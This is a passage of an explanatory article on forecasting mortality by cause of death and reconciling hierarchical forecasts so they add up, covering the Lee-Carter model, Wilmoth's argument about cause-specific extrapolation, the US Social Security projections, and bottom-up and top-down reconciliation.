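# Forecast reconciliation for hierarchical time series and cause-specific mortality

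## Death rates, causes of death and how they are forecast

Forecast reconciliation is a family of statistical methods for adjusting forecasts so that they add up. It applies when some of the quantities being forecast are sums of others. For example, total deaths in a country are the sum of deaths from heart disease, cancer and every other cause. Forecasters usually treat each of these series separately, and the forecasts for the causes rarely sum to the forecast for all deaths. Much of the research is about whether reconciliation also makes the forecasts more accurate.

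Pension systems, insurers and health planners have reasons to want mortality forecasts by cause. A pension system pays for as long as its members live, so a continued fall in deaths from heart disease costs it money. A life insurer pays when people die, so a rise in deaths costs it money. Boumezoued, Coulomb and colleagues (2019) wrote *Modeling and Forecasting Cause-of-Death Mortality* for the Society of Actuaries to help actuaries measure how much of this risk comes from particular causes and challenge projections of total mortality with more detailed forecasts. For example, their forecast of rising drug deaths depends on the opioid crisis continuing, and an actuary who expects the crisis to end can change just the forecast for drug deaths. Health planners use cause-specific forecasts to decide where to spend prevention money and which services to expand.

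### Deaths, exposure and death rates

The raw material is the death count, the number of people who died in a year, usually within one age group and sex. Counts depend on how many people there were to begin with, so demographers divide them by the exposure: the person-years lived by the population at risk of dying in the period. Someone who lives through the whole year contributes one person-year, and someone who dies at the end of March contributes about a quarter of one. Statistical offices seldom add up individual lives in this way. As Nigri, Shang and Ungolo (2026), in *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework*, note, researchers often take the average of the population at the start and end of the year. The US National Center for Health Statistics uses the estimated population on 1 July. The death rate is then

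death rate = deaths in the year ÷ exposure.

*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 639,457 US deaths at ages 65 to 74 in 2025, in a population of about 36.7 million. Dividing deaths by population gives a death rate of 0.01743, or 1,743 deaths per 100,000 person-years. In 2024 the same age group had fewer deaths (628,416) but a higher rate (1,773), because the group was smaller. Some of its growth may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates the population. Errors in a death rate can come from the population estimate as well as the death count.

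A cause-specific death rate is the number of deaths from one cause divided by the exposure of everyone in the age group, whatever they eventually die of. Because all causes share this denominator, their rates add up to the all-cause rate, just as their counts add up to all deaths. Interpreting the cancer death rate as the risk people would face if cancer were the only thing that could kill them requires the further assumption that the causes act independently, which Boumezoued and colleagues make explicitly.

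An older population has more deaths even if every age group is equally healthy, so statisticians compare populations using age-adjusted rates. They calculate these by averaging the age-specific rates using the age structure of a fixed standard population. In the United States, the age-adjusted rate fell 4.6% from 2024 to 2025, to a record low of 689.2 per 100,000, while the number of deaths rose by about 22,000, to 3,094,593.

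### One cause for each death

People often die of several conditions at once. The World Health Organization's *Mortality (Cause of Death) Data* (2012) gives the example of a man with lung cancer who developed pneumonia, which led to fatal septic shock. His type 2 diabetes also contributed. The certifying doctor writes septic shock on the first line of the death certificate, pneumonia below it and lung cancer below that, working back to the condition that began the sequence. Diabetes goes in a separate part for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the sequence.

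A coder, or in some countries a computer program, then selects one condition from the certificate as the underlying cause of death. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, this is the disease or injury that started the chain of events that led to death or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. An international conference agreed in 1948 to use the underlying cause for the main mortality tables. In the example, the underlying cause is lung cancer, so the pneumonia, septic shock and diabetes are not counted. Researchers who want to know how often cancer patients die of septic shock need data that keep every condition on the certificate.

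The underlying cause receives a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), WHO's standard list, whose tenth revision files all cancers under C00 to C97. Each death gets exactly one code, so the causes are mutually exclusive, and every death gets some code, so together they are exhaustive. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, published the final US counts for 2024:

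| Underlying cause | ICD-10 codes | Deaths, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | I00–I09, I11, I13, I20–I51 | 683,491 |
| Cancer | C00–C97 | 619,876 |
| Unintentional injuries | V01–X59, Y85–Y86 | 197,449 |
| Stroke | I60–I69 | 166,852 |
| Chronic lower respiratory diseases | J40–J47 | 145,643 |
| Alzheimer disease | G30 | 116,022 |
| Diabetes | E10–E14 | 94,445 |
| Kidney disease | N00–N07, N17–N19, N25–N27 | 55,081 |
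| Chronic liver disease and cirrhosis | K70, K73–K74 | 52,274 |
| Suicide | *U03, X60–X84, Y87.0 | 48,824 |
| All other causes | remaining codes | 892,709 |
| **All causes** | | **3,072,666** |

The rows sum exactly to the last line only because they include a residual row, which holds 29% of all deaths, more than any named cause. Forecasters who want their causes to cover all deaths have to forecast that mixture too.

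Researchers can choose how finely to divide deaths by cause. The Human Cause-of-Death Database, a public collection that recodes national data to common lists, has a short list of 16 causes and an intermediate list of 104. Boumezoued and colleagues regrouped the intermediate list into 11, and Nigri and colleagues worked with six. Finer lists separate causes with different trends, but they leave fewer deaths in each cell, which makes the rates noisier. WHO also revises the ICD periodically, which can move deaths from one category to another even when nothing about the deaths has changed.

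The provisional 2025 figures show that deaths from a single cause can change much more than total deaths. Total deaths rose by 0.7%, while deaths from influenza and pneumonia rose by 17%, from 48,139 to 56,511, moving from eleventh to eighth among the leading causes. Deaths from heart disease (694,708) and cancer (622,832) rose slightly. Deaths from unintentional injuries fell to 184,265, although Ahmad and colleagues warn that certificates for these deaths arrive late and the final count will probably be higher. Suicide deaths hardly changed, at 48,789, but suicide dropped out of the ten leading causes.

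### The Lee-Carter model

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the best-known method for extrapolating death rates in 1992. Their model describes the logarithm of the death rate at age x in year t:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + error

Working in logarithms keeps every forecast rate above zero, and it turns a steady percentage decline into a straight line.

The first term, a(x), is the age profile, the average log death rate at each age over the years of data. For all causes together, it is high in infancy, lowest in childhood, and rises in nearly a straight line after about age 40. The time index k(t) has one value per year, shared by all ages, and falls when mortality falls. The term b(x) measures how much the log rate at age x changes when k(t) changes, which differs by age. The error term is the remainder. Doubling every b(x) while halving every k(t) would leave the fitted rates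 unchanged, so statisticians fix the values by convention, usually by making the b(x) sum to one and the k(t) sum to zero.

To forecast, they hold a(x) and b(x) fixed and extrapolate only k(t). The usual choice is a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + random shock

Here d, the drift, is the average yearly change in the index. The central forecast h years ahead is the last value of k plus h times d, so the forecasts follow a straight line. If b(x) is 0.1 at some age and d is −0.2, the log death rate at that age falls by 0.02 a year, and a rate of 500 per 100,000 drops to about 409 after ten years. The shocks accumulate, so the uncertainty around the line widens roughly in proportion to the square root of h. A random walk with drift is one of the simplest ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors, often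 after converting it to year-to-year changes.

To forecast by cause, a statistician can fit the same formula to each cause of death separately, with a new a(x), b(x) and k(t) each time. Boumezoued and colleagues did this for their 11 causes, separately for men and women, using US data from 1999 to 2016. For men, they estimated a drift of −0.143 for cardiovascular disease, +0.096 for dementia and +0.201 for drug abuse. The signs show the direction of each trend, but the sizes cannot be compared across causes because each drift is multiplied by a different b(x).

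The forecasts depend heavily on which years are used to estimate the drift. The decline in cardiovascular mortality slowed around 2010. Boumezoued and colleagues located this break with a statistical test and estimated the trend only from the years after it. This is sensible because the older, steeper trend had stopped, but it means that the long-run forecast for the largest cause of death is based on about six annual changes. They also estimated how the yearly shocks to different causes move together, which affects the uncertainty around the forecasts but doesn't make the central forecasts consistent with a separate forecast of total deaths.

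Each of these is a base forecast, meaning a forecast of one series made on its own. Base forecasts are the input to reconciliation and can come from Lee-Carter, an ARIMA model fitted directly to the series, or any other method.

### Measuring forecast error

A model with enough parameters can match past data closely and still forecast badly. Researchers therefore test models out of sample, by fitting them to earlier years and comparing their forecasts for later years with what happened. Nigri and colleagues fitted several models to US death rates from 1989 to 2008 and scored their forecasts for 2009 to 2023. The later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, which no extrapolation from 2008 could have anticipated, so some of the difference between two methods in such a test may be luck. Repeating the test with different cut-off years makes the comparison more reliable.

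Three measures of forecast error are common. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses the size of each error as a percentage of the true value before averaging. It is undefined when a true value is zero, as it can be for a rare cause at a young age, and so is the logarithm of that value. Many papers report a relative RMSE, which is the RMSE of one method divided by that of another. A value below 1 means that the first method has smaller errors by this measure.

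All of these depend on whether errors are measured in death rates or in their logarithms, and the choice can reverse a ranking of forecasting methods. In 2025, the US death rate was 14.0 per 100,000 at ages 5 to 14 and 12,787.5 per 100,000 at ages 85 and over. Suppose method A forecasts both rates 10% too high, while method B's forecasts are 50% too high for the children and 1% too high for the oldest group.

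| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of rates (per 100,000) | 904 | 91 |
| MAE of rates (per 100,000) | 640 | 67 |
| RMSE of log rates | 0.095 | 0.287 |
| MAPE | 10% | 25.5% |

Method B looks ten times better on rates and three times worse on log rates. On the plain scale, the result depends almost entirely on the oldest group, because its rate is about 900 times higher. On the log scale, a 10% error counts the same at any age. The right scale depends on what the forecast is for. A 10% error at ages 85 and over amounts to 90,000 deaths, which matters far more for a pension system than a 50% error among schoolchildren, which amounts to fewer than 3,000. For someone planning child health services, the error among schoolchildren matters more.

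In comparisons on real data, too, the ranking of methods can depend on the outcome and the error measure. For US women, Nigri and colleagues found that a compositional method, which forecasts the distribution of deaths instead of death rates, had a lower average RMSE across the six causes than separate Lee-Carter models (0.0031 against 0.0083). On total mortality, its error was about eleven times as large as that of the Lee-Carter models (0.1464 against 0.0134). For US men, one version of Nigri and colleagues' own model had the lowest average RMSE across causes and another had the lowest average MAE.

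It is also unclear which scale these figures are on. The paper's formulas define the errors on log rates, but several methods achieved an RMSE of 0.0004 for injuries and other external causes among women. On the log scale, that would mean typical misses of 0.04% over a fifteen-year horizon, and no mortality forecast is that accurate. If the errors are in the rates themselves, 0.0004 is 40 deaths per 100,000, which is believable, and the oldest age groups dominate the scores.

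## Why cause-by-cause forecasts and all-cause forecasts disagree

Extrapolating the death rate from each cause and adding up the results almost always gives a different forecast of total mortality from extrapolating the all-cause death rate over the same years of data. The sum over causes is usually higher. If the death rate from each cause keeps changing at its own steady rate, the causes that decline most slowly make up a growing share of deaths, and the decline in total mortality slows towards the rate of the slowest cause. If the death rate from one cause is rising, total mortality eventually rises too. The demographer John Wilmoth explained this in a 1995 paper and restated it in *Overview and Discussion of the Social Security Mortality Projections* (2005), while reviewing the official mortality projections for US public pensions.

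### The arithmetic

Write m(i,t) for the death rate from cause i in year t, and suppose each cause follows its own exponential trend:

m(i,t) = m(i,0) × exp(r(i) × t)

Here r(i) is the slope of the log death rate. A slope of −0.03 is a fall of 3% a year, compounded continuously. Let s(i,t) be the share of all deaths due to cause i. Differentiating the logarithm of the total gives its slope, R(t):

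R(t) = Σ s(i,t) × r(i)

The slope of the log total is therefore the average of the cause slopes, weighted by their shares of deaths. The cause slopes are constant but the shares are not. The share of cause i changes at the rate s(i,t) × [r(i) − R(t)], so it grows if the cause is falling more slowly than the total. Substituting this into the derivative of R(t) gives

dR/dt = Σ s(i,t) × [r(i) − R(t)] × r(i) = Σ s(i,t) × [r(i) − R(t)]²

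The last two sums are equal because the weighted deviations from an average add up to zero. The final expression is the share-weighted variance of the cause slopes, which is never negative and is zero only when all causes change at the same rate. If the rates differ, a falling total therefore flattens and may eventually turn upward. On a log scale, the total curves upward, so a straight line fitted to its past runs below it in the future.

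An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Causes A and B each kill 500 people per 100,000 today. The death rate from A falls by 3% a year and the rate from B rises by 1% a year, both compounded continuously.

| Years from today | Cause A | Cause B | Sum of causes | Slope of the sum (% a year) | Past trend of the total, extended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 911 | 409 | 1,320 | −1.76 | | |
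| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | −1.00 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 274 | 611 | 885 | −0.24 | 757 | 128 |
| 40 | 151 | 746 | 897 | +0.33 | 574 | 323 |

Over the past 20 years the total fell from 1,320 to 1,000, an average of 1.39% a year. Another 20 years at that pace would bring it to 757. The separate forecasts for A and B add up to 885, which is 128 deaths per 100,000 higher. Their sum falls to 877 after about 27 years and then rises, even though A keeps declining at the same rate.

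About half of the gap at 20 years comes from the choice of base period. The total is now falling by only 1% a year, and extending that rate instead of the 20-year average would give 819 deaths per 100,000. The other 66 deaths per 100,000 in the gap come from future slowing of the decline, so a shorter base period narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

The example does not show which forecast is better. The correct figure is 885 if both causes keep to their trends and 757 if the total keeps to its trend, but in the second case mortality from at least one cause has to be lower than its own trend implies. If A is at 274, for instance, B has to be at 483, slightly below today's level instead of well above it. In *Coherent forecasting of multiple-decrement life tables*, Oeppen proposes forecasting how deaths are divided among ages and causes, to avoid the gap from the start rather than reconcile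 the two forecasts afterwards.

### What happens when trends bend

Real causes of death do not keep to constant slopes. When the slopes change, the rate of change of R(t) has a second term:

dR/dt = variance of the cause slopes + share-weighted average change in the cause slopes

If the second term is negative and large enough, the decline in total mortality speeds up. This happened in the United States at ages 65 and over, where the age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.56% a year from 1900 to 1950 and by 0.91% a year from 1950 to 2000. Wilmoth attributes the acceleration to an unprecedented fall in mortality from some causes, especially cardiovascular disease, that began in the late 1960s. Constant trends by cause could not have produced this acceleration. At ages 15 to 64, however, the decline slowed from 1.52% to 1.22% a year.

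The formula also helps to interpret an argument for ignoring causes. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (Waldron, 2005) recounts that a 1999 expert panel advising on US Social Security pointed out that total mortality had fallen at a remarkably steady rate over a century in which the main causes of death changed completely. For the slope to stay constant while causes move at different speeds, the cause trends must bend downward, on average, by just enough to cancel the variance. This could plausibly happen because research money and medical attention can move to other diseases when deaths from one disease fall, but nothing guarantees that the two terms will cancel in future.

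Past changes in trend have less effect on which of the two forecasts is higher, because a random walk with drift takes its slope from only the first and last observations. Replacing each cause's history with a smooth exponential path between those two points would leave the total at each end and all the forecasts unchanged, so the earlier derivation applies. If every forecast uses the same years and starts from the latest observed rates, the sum over causes can't be lower than the all-cause forecast, whatever happened between the first and last years.

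Other methods have no such guarantee. The forecaster might fit a curve instead of a straight line to a cause whose trend has reversed, or use different years for different causes, as Boumezoued and colleagues did for cardiovascular disease. Alai, Gaille and Sherris (2013), in *Modelling Cause-of-Death Mortality and the Impact of Cause-Elimination*, accordingly describe Wilmoth's 1995 result as demonstrated for specific models, including Lee-Carter.

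Men in England and Wales are a good test case because their lung cancer mortality rose steeply after 1950 and began to fall in the 1970s. In 2000, they could expect to live 18.1 of the 25 years between ages 60 and 85. Straight lines fitted to log death rates for 1950 to 2000 raise this to 20.0 years by 2050 when all causes are taken together. The same method applied to five groups of causes leaves it at about 18, because it has lung cancer rising for another half-century, from 10% of mortality at these ages to 31%. Nobody would make that forecast knowing that lung cancer was already falling. Fitting only the years after the turn gives more sensible results, but a gap remains:

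| Method, fitted to 1981–2000 | Years lived between 60 and 85 in 2050, all causes together | Same, sum of five causes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 22.0 | 20.2 |
| Lee-Carter | 22.0 | 20.1 |
| Age-period-cohort | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Most of the remaining gap comes from a mixed group of other cancers, for which mortality was still rising. The age-period-cohort model adds a term for year of birth to the usual terms for age and calendar year. It can therefore detect a generation's lower risk while that generation is young, before the lower risk shows in the death rates of older people. This model shrinks the gap from about two years to less than one.

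### Which forecast has been closer

The size of the gap does not measure accuracy, which requires an out-of-sample test. Most of the same kinds of models do poorly when fitted to data on English and Welsh men from 1950 to 1980 and used to forecast to 2000. For all causes together, straight lines and Lee-Carter both forecast a little under 16 years lived between ages 60 and 85, but the true figure was 18.1. Fitting straight lines to each cause and adding them up gives about 15. The age-period-cohort model applied to each cause comes within half a year of the true figure.

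Dividing deaths by cause made the linear extrapolation, which was already poor, even less accurate. The model that did well included information about generations, and lung cancer rates differ greatly between generations because their smoking habits did. No model fully anticipated the fall in cardiovascular mortality, since the data up to 1980 showed little sign of it. This was a single test on one sex in one country, and its data ended just before old-age mortality began to fall faster. A forecast made at another date might have erred in the other direction.

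*Trends in causes of death in low-mortality countries* (Bongaarts, 2014) also uses smoking as its main example. Deaths due to smoking rose for decades and have since levelled off or declined. Extrapolating total mortality over the whole period treats the damage from smoking as part of the long-run trend. Bongaarts concluded that most low-mortality countries' projections are too pessimistic, and that their pension and health care costs will probably be higher than planned (Medical Xpress, *New study finds flaws in mortality projections*, 2014).

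Bongaarts supports using information about causes but concludes that forecasting each cause separately is unlikely to help, because trends in medical causes have changed abruptly in the past and are hard to predict. These positions are compatible because smoking is not itself a category of underlying cause. It contributes to deaths that coders file under lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease. A forecaster can estimate the deaths due to smoking, project them separately using what is known about each generation's smoking habits, and extrapolate all other deaths as one series.

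### The argument over US Social Security

The Board of Trustees of US Social Security, which pays public pensions, publishes a 75-year projection of the system's finances every year. For decades the Trustees have projected mortality by cause. In 2003 they used 70 assumed rates of decline, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes and seven groups of causes. An outside expert group, the 2003 Technical Panel, recommended dropping the causes and making assumptions about all-cause mortality at each age instead. Wilmoth was the panel member mainly responsible for mortality, so his 2005 review also defends his own advice.

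The Panel objected that consistent data by cause went back only to 1979, a short record from which to derive rates for the next century. It also objected that nobody had a good model of how a fall in one cause affects the others, which made it hard to judge whether 70 assumptions were consistent. Its other objection was that the slowdown built into the method was difficult to see. The Panel accepted that mortality decline might slow in the very long run, but it wanted forecasters to say so openly instead of letting the slowdown emerge from the changing mix of causes. Waldron also cites researchers who found the underlying cause of death harder to identify from about age 90. In *A lost cause*, the actuary Richards later warned other actuaries about the risks of extrapolating by cause.

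One of Wilmoth's examples is the Trustees' assumption that cancer mortality at ages 65 to 84 would eventually fall by 0.5% a year. He could not find where the number came from, since between 1979 and 1999 the rate had risen slightly for men and by 1.13% a year for women. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) shows that from 2014 to 2024 it fell by 2.04% a year for men and 1.83% for women. The assumption was for 2027 onwards, so it is too early to assess its accuracy. But the Trustees' poorly documented judgement correctly anticipated a decline, when extrapolating the trend by cause would have predicted a rise.

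The Panel expected life expectancy at birth to reach 84.4 years in 2070, compared with the Trustees' 82.8. Its mortality assumptions would have added 0.24% of national payroll to a projected 75-year shortfall of 1.92%. The main difference was in how fast each expected mortality to fall from the start, and little of it came from the changing shares of deaths from each cause. At ages 65 and over, the Trustees' implied rate of decline slowed only from 0.70% a year before 2027 to 0.68% over the following 50 years, while the Panel assumed 0.84% and then 0.90%.

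The forecasts can now be partly checked. The age-adjusted death rate fell by about 0.9% a year from 2000 to 2024. For 2000 to 2027, the Trustees had assumed 0.78% and the Panel 0.93%, so the Panel has been closer so far. Offsetting errors helped the Panel, because mortality at ages 65 and over fell faster than either side expected, while mortality below 65 fell more slowly. The Trustees were closer on life expectancy at birth, which is more sensitive to deaths at young ages. It was 78.4 years in 2023, compared with about 78.8 for the Trustees and 79.3 for the Panel, interpolating between the published figures for 2020 and 2030. The pandemic and the rise in drug deaths, which neither side had forecast, affected both comparisons.

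### What the Trustees do now

The Trustees still project mortality by cause, now with six groups. They estimate starting trends from 2009 to 2019 and 2024, leaving out the years most affected by the pandemic, and then move quickly towards "ultimate" rates that apply in full from 2050. These are the figures for men aged 65 to 84, as yearly changes in the death rate:

| Cause | 1979–2024 | 2014–2024 | Assumed from 2050 |
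|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | −2.52% | −0.77% | −1.9% |
| Cancer | −1.13% | −2.04% | −0.9% |
| Violence and accidents | −0.04% | +2.11% | −0.5% |
| Respiratory disease | −0.71% | −2.18% | −0.3% |
| Dementia | +6.01% | +0.58% | −0.1% |
| Other | +0.42% | +1.15% | −0.3% |
| All causes | −1.27% | −0.66% | −0.73% |

The last column is clearly not an extrapolation of the first. If dementia mortality grew at 6.01% a year, it would increase more than eighteenfold in 50 years and far exceed mortality from any other cause. The Trustees assume that dementia mortality will fall slightly, although the government researchers they consulted were pessimistic about treatments. They also reduce any upward starting trend by a quarter, which from the first year dampens the effect Wilmoth described.

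The assumed rates span only 1.8 percentage points, so their variance is at most 0.9 squared. The decline in total mortality in this group can therefore slow by no more than about 0.008 percentage points a year, a fifth of today's 0.04 points in the example of causes A and B. The Trustees avoid most of the pessimism of cause-by-cause forecasts by overriding the cause trends. Waldron reports that earlier Trustees likewise used the causes to guide their projections rather than determine them.

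The Social Security Administration defends this approach by arguing that future conditions will differ from past ones. Antibiotics, clean water and the introduction of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, each lowered mortality in ways that are hard to repeat. The agency also argues, contrary to the Panel, that listing assumptions by cause makes them easier to inspect. This argument has some merit, since readers can dispute individual rows of the table above, such as the one for cardiovascular disease. At ages 85 and over, the Trustees assume that cardiovascular mortality will eventually fall by 1.5% a year. Medical experts at Johns Hopkins University, whose 2016 study the agency uses as a benchmark, expected it to fall by only 0.5% a year for women and 0.6% for men between 2009 and 2040. The agency emphasises how closely the two sets of figures agree on cancer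 and respiratory disease.

Together, the assumptions imply that mortality will fall more slowly than in the past. According to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the age-adjusted death rate will fall by 0.73% a year from 2025 to 2100, compared with 0.82% from 1979 to 2024 and 1.00% since 1900. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls the mortality assumptions unpersuasive. The 2015 technical panel endorsed assumptions by cause, while the 2019 panel supported them for only about the first 20 years. Both favored assuming that total mortality would fall by about 1% a year in the long run.

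The Congressional Budget Office projects mortality without using causes of death. It assumes that after 2028 mortality in each five-year age group will fall at its average rate for 1950 to 2019. It projects a life expectancy of 82.3 years in 2056, only 0.6 years above the Trustees' figure. The Census Bureau's projection for the same year is 83.8. In 2016 Ronald Lee, who co-developed the Lee-Carter model, also projected US mortality without using causes, and his death rates gave Social Security about the same 75-year balance as the Trustees' rates from the year before.

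## What it means for forecasts to add up, and building them from one level

In the example of causes A and B, the separate forecasts for 20 years from today are 274 deaths per 100,000 from A, 611 from B and 757 from all causes. They cannot all be right, because 274 and 611 add up to 885. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) calls forecasts coherent if they respect the constraints that hold in the data. Death rates from A and B have always added up to the all-cause rate, so coherent forecasts must do the same. The oldest way to make forecasts coherent is to forecast only one level of the hierarchy and calculate the rest from it.

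### The sums as matrices

Statisticians write the sums in matrix form, so that one formula covers a hierarchy of any size:

y = S b

The vector b holds the bottom-level series, y holds every series in the hierarchy, and S is the summing matrix. For the two causes, b = (A, B), y = (total, A, B) and

S = [1 1; 1 0; 0 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. The first row adds A and B to give the total, and the other two rows copy A and B unchanged. Forecasts are coherent if a single b produces all of them. For example, b = (274, 611) produces (885, 274, 611), but no b produces (757, 274, 611).

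The same rule can also take the form of a constraint:

C y = 0, with C = [1 −1 −1]

This multiplies out to total − A − B = 0. For the base forecasts, the left side is 757 − 274 − 611 = −128, which is the gap with its sign reversed. With three series and one constraint, only two of the series can vary freely, so all coherent combinations lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025) call the general version of this plane the "coherent subspace" in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*. Base forecasts usually lie off the plane, even though past data always lie on it.

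Real classifications group causes, which adds rows to S. This table shows a small tree with the final US death counts for 2024. The ones and zeros form the summing matrix, with one column for each bottom-level series.

| Series | Heart disease | Stroke | Unintentional injuries | Suicide | Everything else | Deaths, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,072,666 |
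| Heart disease and stroke | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 850,343 |
| Injuries and suicide | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 246,273 |
| Heart disease | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 683,491 |
| Stroke | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 166,852 |
| Unintentional injuries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 197,449 |
| Suicide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 48,824 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,976,050 |

Five of the eight series are at the bottom level, so C has three rows, one for each sum. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause worldwide, uses a much larger tree. According to *The burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors by voivodship in Poland*, it has four nested levels. The broadest has three groups: injuries, non-communicable diseases, and a group that combines communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases.

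Deaths can also be divided in several ways at once. Two causes and two sexes give four bottom-level series, such as deaths of men from cause A. Adding these up gives two cause totals, two sex totals and a grand total, which makes nine series. This is a crossed grouping rather than a tree, because each bottom-level series counts toward both a cause total and a sex total. The equation y = S b still works, since each row of S marks the bottom-level series that its total includes.

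The number of series grows quickly. With 11 causes, two sexes and ten age groups, there are 220 bottom-level series and 396 in total. Groupings can also combine nested and crossed categories. Shang and Hyndman (2016), in *Grouped functional time series forecasting*, used Japanese death rates for 47 prefectures within eight regions, all divided by sex, which gave 94 bottom-level series and 168 in total.

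The constraint form is more general because it doesn't need a shared bottom level. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2022) uses 95 series from Australia's national accounts, including 15 for income and 79 for expenditure. Total income and total expenditure must both equal gross domestic product, although neither side is a breakdown of the other. The same problem would arise if a statistical office published deaths by cause and deaths by region, but not deaths from each cause in each region. C would then have one row for the causes and one for the regions.

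### Which measures add up

Death counts add up however the deaths are divided, provided that each death falls into exactly one category. Death rates add up across causes because all causes share the same exposure. Regions, sexes and age groups have separate exposures, so their combined rate is an average weighted by population. If a region of 1 million people has 800 deaths per 100,000 and a region of 3 million has 1,200, the rate for both together is 1,100.

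| Measure | Across causes | Across regions or sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Death counts | Yes | Yes |
| Death rates at one age | Yes | Only with population weights |
| Age-adjusted death rates | Yes | No |
| Log death rates | No | No |
| Life expectancy | No | No |

Age-adjusted rates add up across causes because every cause gets the same fixed age weights. They don't combine exactly across regions, even with population weights, because a region may have a large share of a country's old people and a small share of its children. The forecaster has to combine the regional rates at each age before adjusting for age.

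Log rates need particular care because the Lee-Carter model forecasts them. In the example, today's log rates are 6.2 for each cause, which sum to 12.4, but the log of the total rate is 6.9. A forecaster therefore has to convert the forecasts back into rates before checking whether they add up. Girolimetto and colleagues point out that taking logs doesn't help when the data contain both ratios and sums. It turns the definition of a death rate into a subtraction (log deaths minus log exposure), but it also turns the sums of deaths into non-linear formulas.

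Converting log forecasts back to rates can create a small gap by itself. If the errors in a log rate follow a normal distribution, converting its central forecast gives the median of the possible rates, which is lower than the mean. For example, if the log forecast for B has a standard error of 0.3, the median is 611 and the mean is 639. Unlike the means, the medians of the causes generally don't add up to the median of the total.

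Life expectancy depends on the death rates at every age in a non-linear way. If the death rate were 0.01 a year at every age, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 years. If two causes each accounted for half of this rate, life expectancy with only one of them would be 200 years. The two figures of 200 neither add up nor average to 100. To get a life expectancy consistent with the forecasts by cause, the forecaster has to make the death rates coherent first and then calculate life expectancy from them.

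### Coherence between populations

Demographers also use "coherent" for a different property, which comes from Nan Li and Ronald Lee's 2005 extension of the Lee-Carter model to related populations, such as neighbouring countries or the two sexes. When such populations are forecast separately, their forecasts may drift apart without limit or cross implausibly. *Multipopulation mortality modelling and forecasting* gives the example of men, whose death rates have consistently been higher than women's. If men's rates start 50% higher and fall by 2% a year while women's fall by 1%, separate extrapolations put men's rates below women's after about 40 years.

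The Li-Lee model, as *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries* presents it, describes the death rate at age x in year t in population p:

log m(x,t,p) = a(x,p) + B(x)K(t) + b(x,p)k(t,p) + error

All the populations share the index K(t), which usually follows a random walk with drift. The second index, k(t,p), describes how population p departs from the common trend. *Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model* explains that the forecaster models this index as a stationary process, which tends to return to a fixed average. The departures therefore fade over time, and the ratio between any two populations' death rates at a given age settles to a constant.

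Forecasts can have either kind of coherence without the other. The forecasts of 274, 611 and 885 add up exactly, but the ratio of B to A grows without limit, from 1 today to 2.2 after 20 years and 55 after a century. If a demographer instead forecasts men and women with the Li-Lee model and both sexes combined with an ordinary Lee-Carter model, the rates for men and women will stay in proportion, but their weighted average will probably differ from the combined forecast.

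A constant ratio is a sensible requirement for neighbouring countries, which share medical knowledge and many habits. It makes less sense for causes of death, because there is no general reason for two diseases to end up declining at the same pace. Among older US men, for example, dementia and cardiovascular mortality have moved in opposite directions. Research on forecast reconciliation uses "coherent" in the additive sense, meaning that the forecasts for the parts sum to the forecast for the total.

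### Bottom-up forecasting

Bottom-up forecasting uses only the base forecasts of the bottom-level series and adds them up. In the example it keeps 274 for A and 611 for B, and forecasts 885 for the total. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, showed that this and the other traditional methods fit one formula:

ỹ = S G ŷ

Here ŷ holds the base forecasts of all the series, and ỹ holds the coherent forecasts. The matrix G turns the base forecasts into a set of bottom-level forecasts, and S adds those up. (Hyndman and colleagues called this matrix P, but many later papers call it G.) For bottom-up forecasting of the two causes,

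G = [0 1 0; 0 0 1]

The column of zeros removes the total's own forecast from the calculation.

The main advantage is that each cause keeps its own trend, so differences between causes aren't lost by adding them together first. The disadvantage is that the total depends entirely on the forecasts for the causes. If one of them is badly wrong, as with the extrapolation of lung cancer among English and Welsh men, the total includes the whole error. A steady trend in total mortality can't correct it because the method doesn't use that trend.

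Bottom-level series are also noisier. Chance variation in death counts is roughly Poisson, so the count for a group averaging 25 deaths a year typically varies by about 5, or 20%. Suppose the group's population and true risk never change, and a forecaster draws a straight line through two observations of its log death rate, 20 years apart, and extends it another 20 years. The forecast count is then the last count squared, divided by the first. Chance alone produces a typical error of about 45%, compared with about 2% for a group with 10,000 deaths a year.

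Most of these errors cancel when the forecaster adds up many small groups. But if one exponential trend is too steep and another is too shallow by the same amount, the first overshoots by more than the second undershoots, so in this case the sum would still be about 9% too high on average. The Lee-Carter model reduces the noise by estimating one time index from all ages together.

### Top-down forecasting

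Top-down forecasting starts with the total and divides it among the bottom-level series. For two causes with shares p₁ and p₂, the matrix is

G = [p₁ 0 0; p₂ 0 0]

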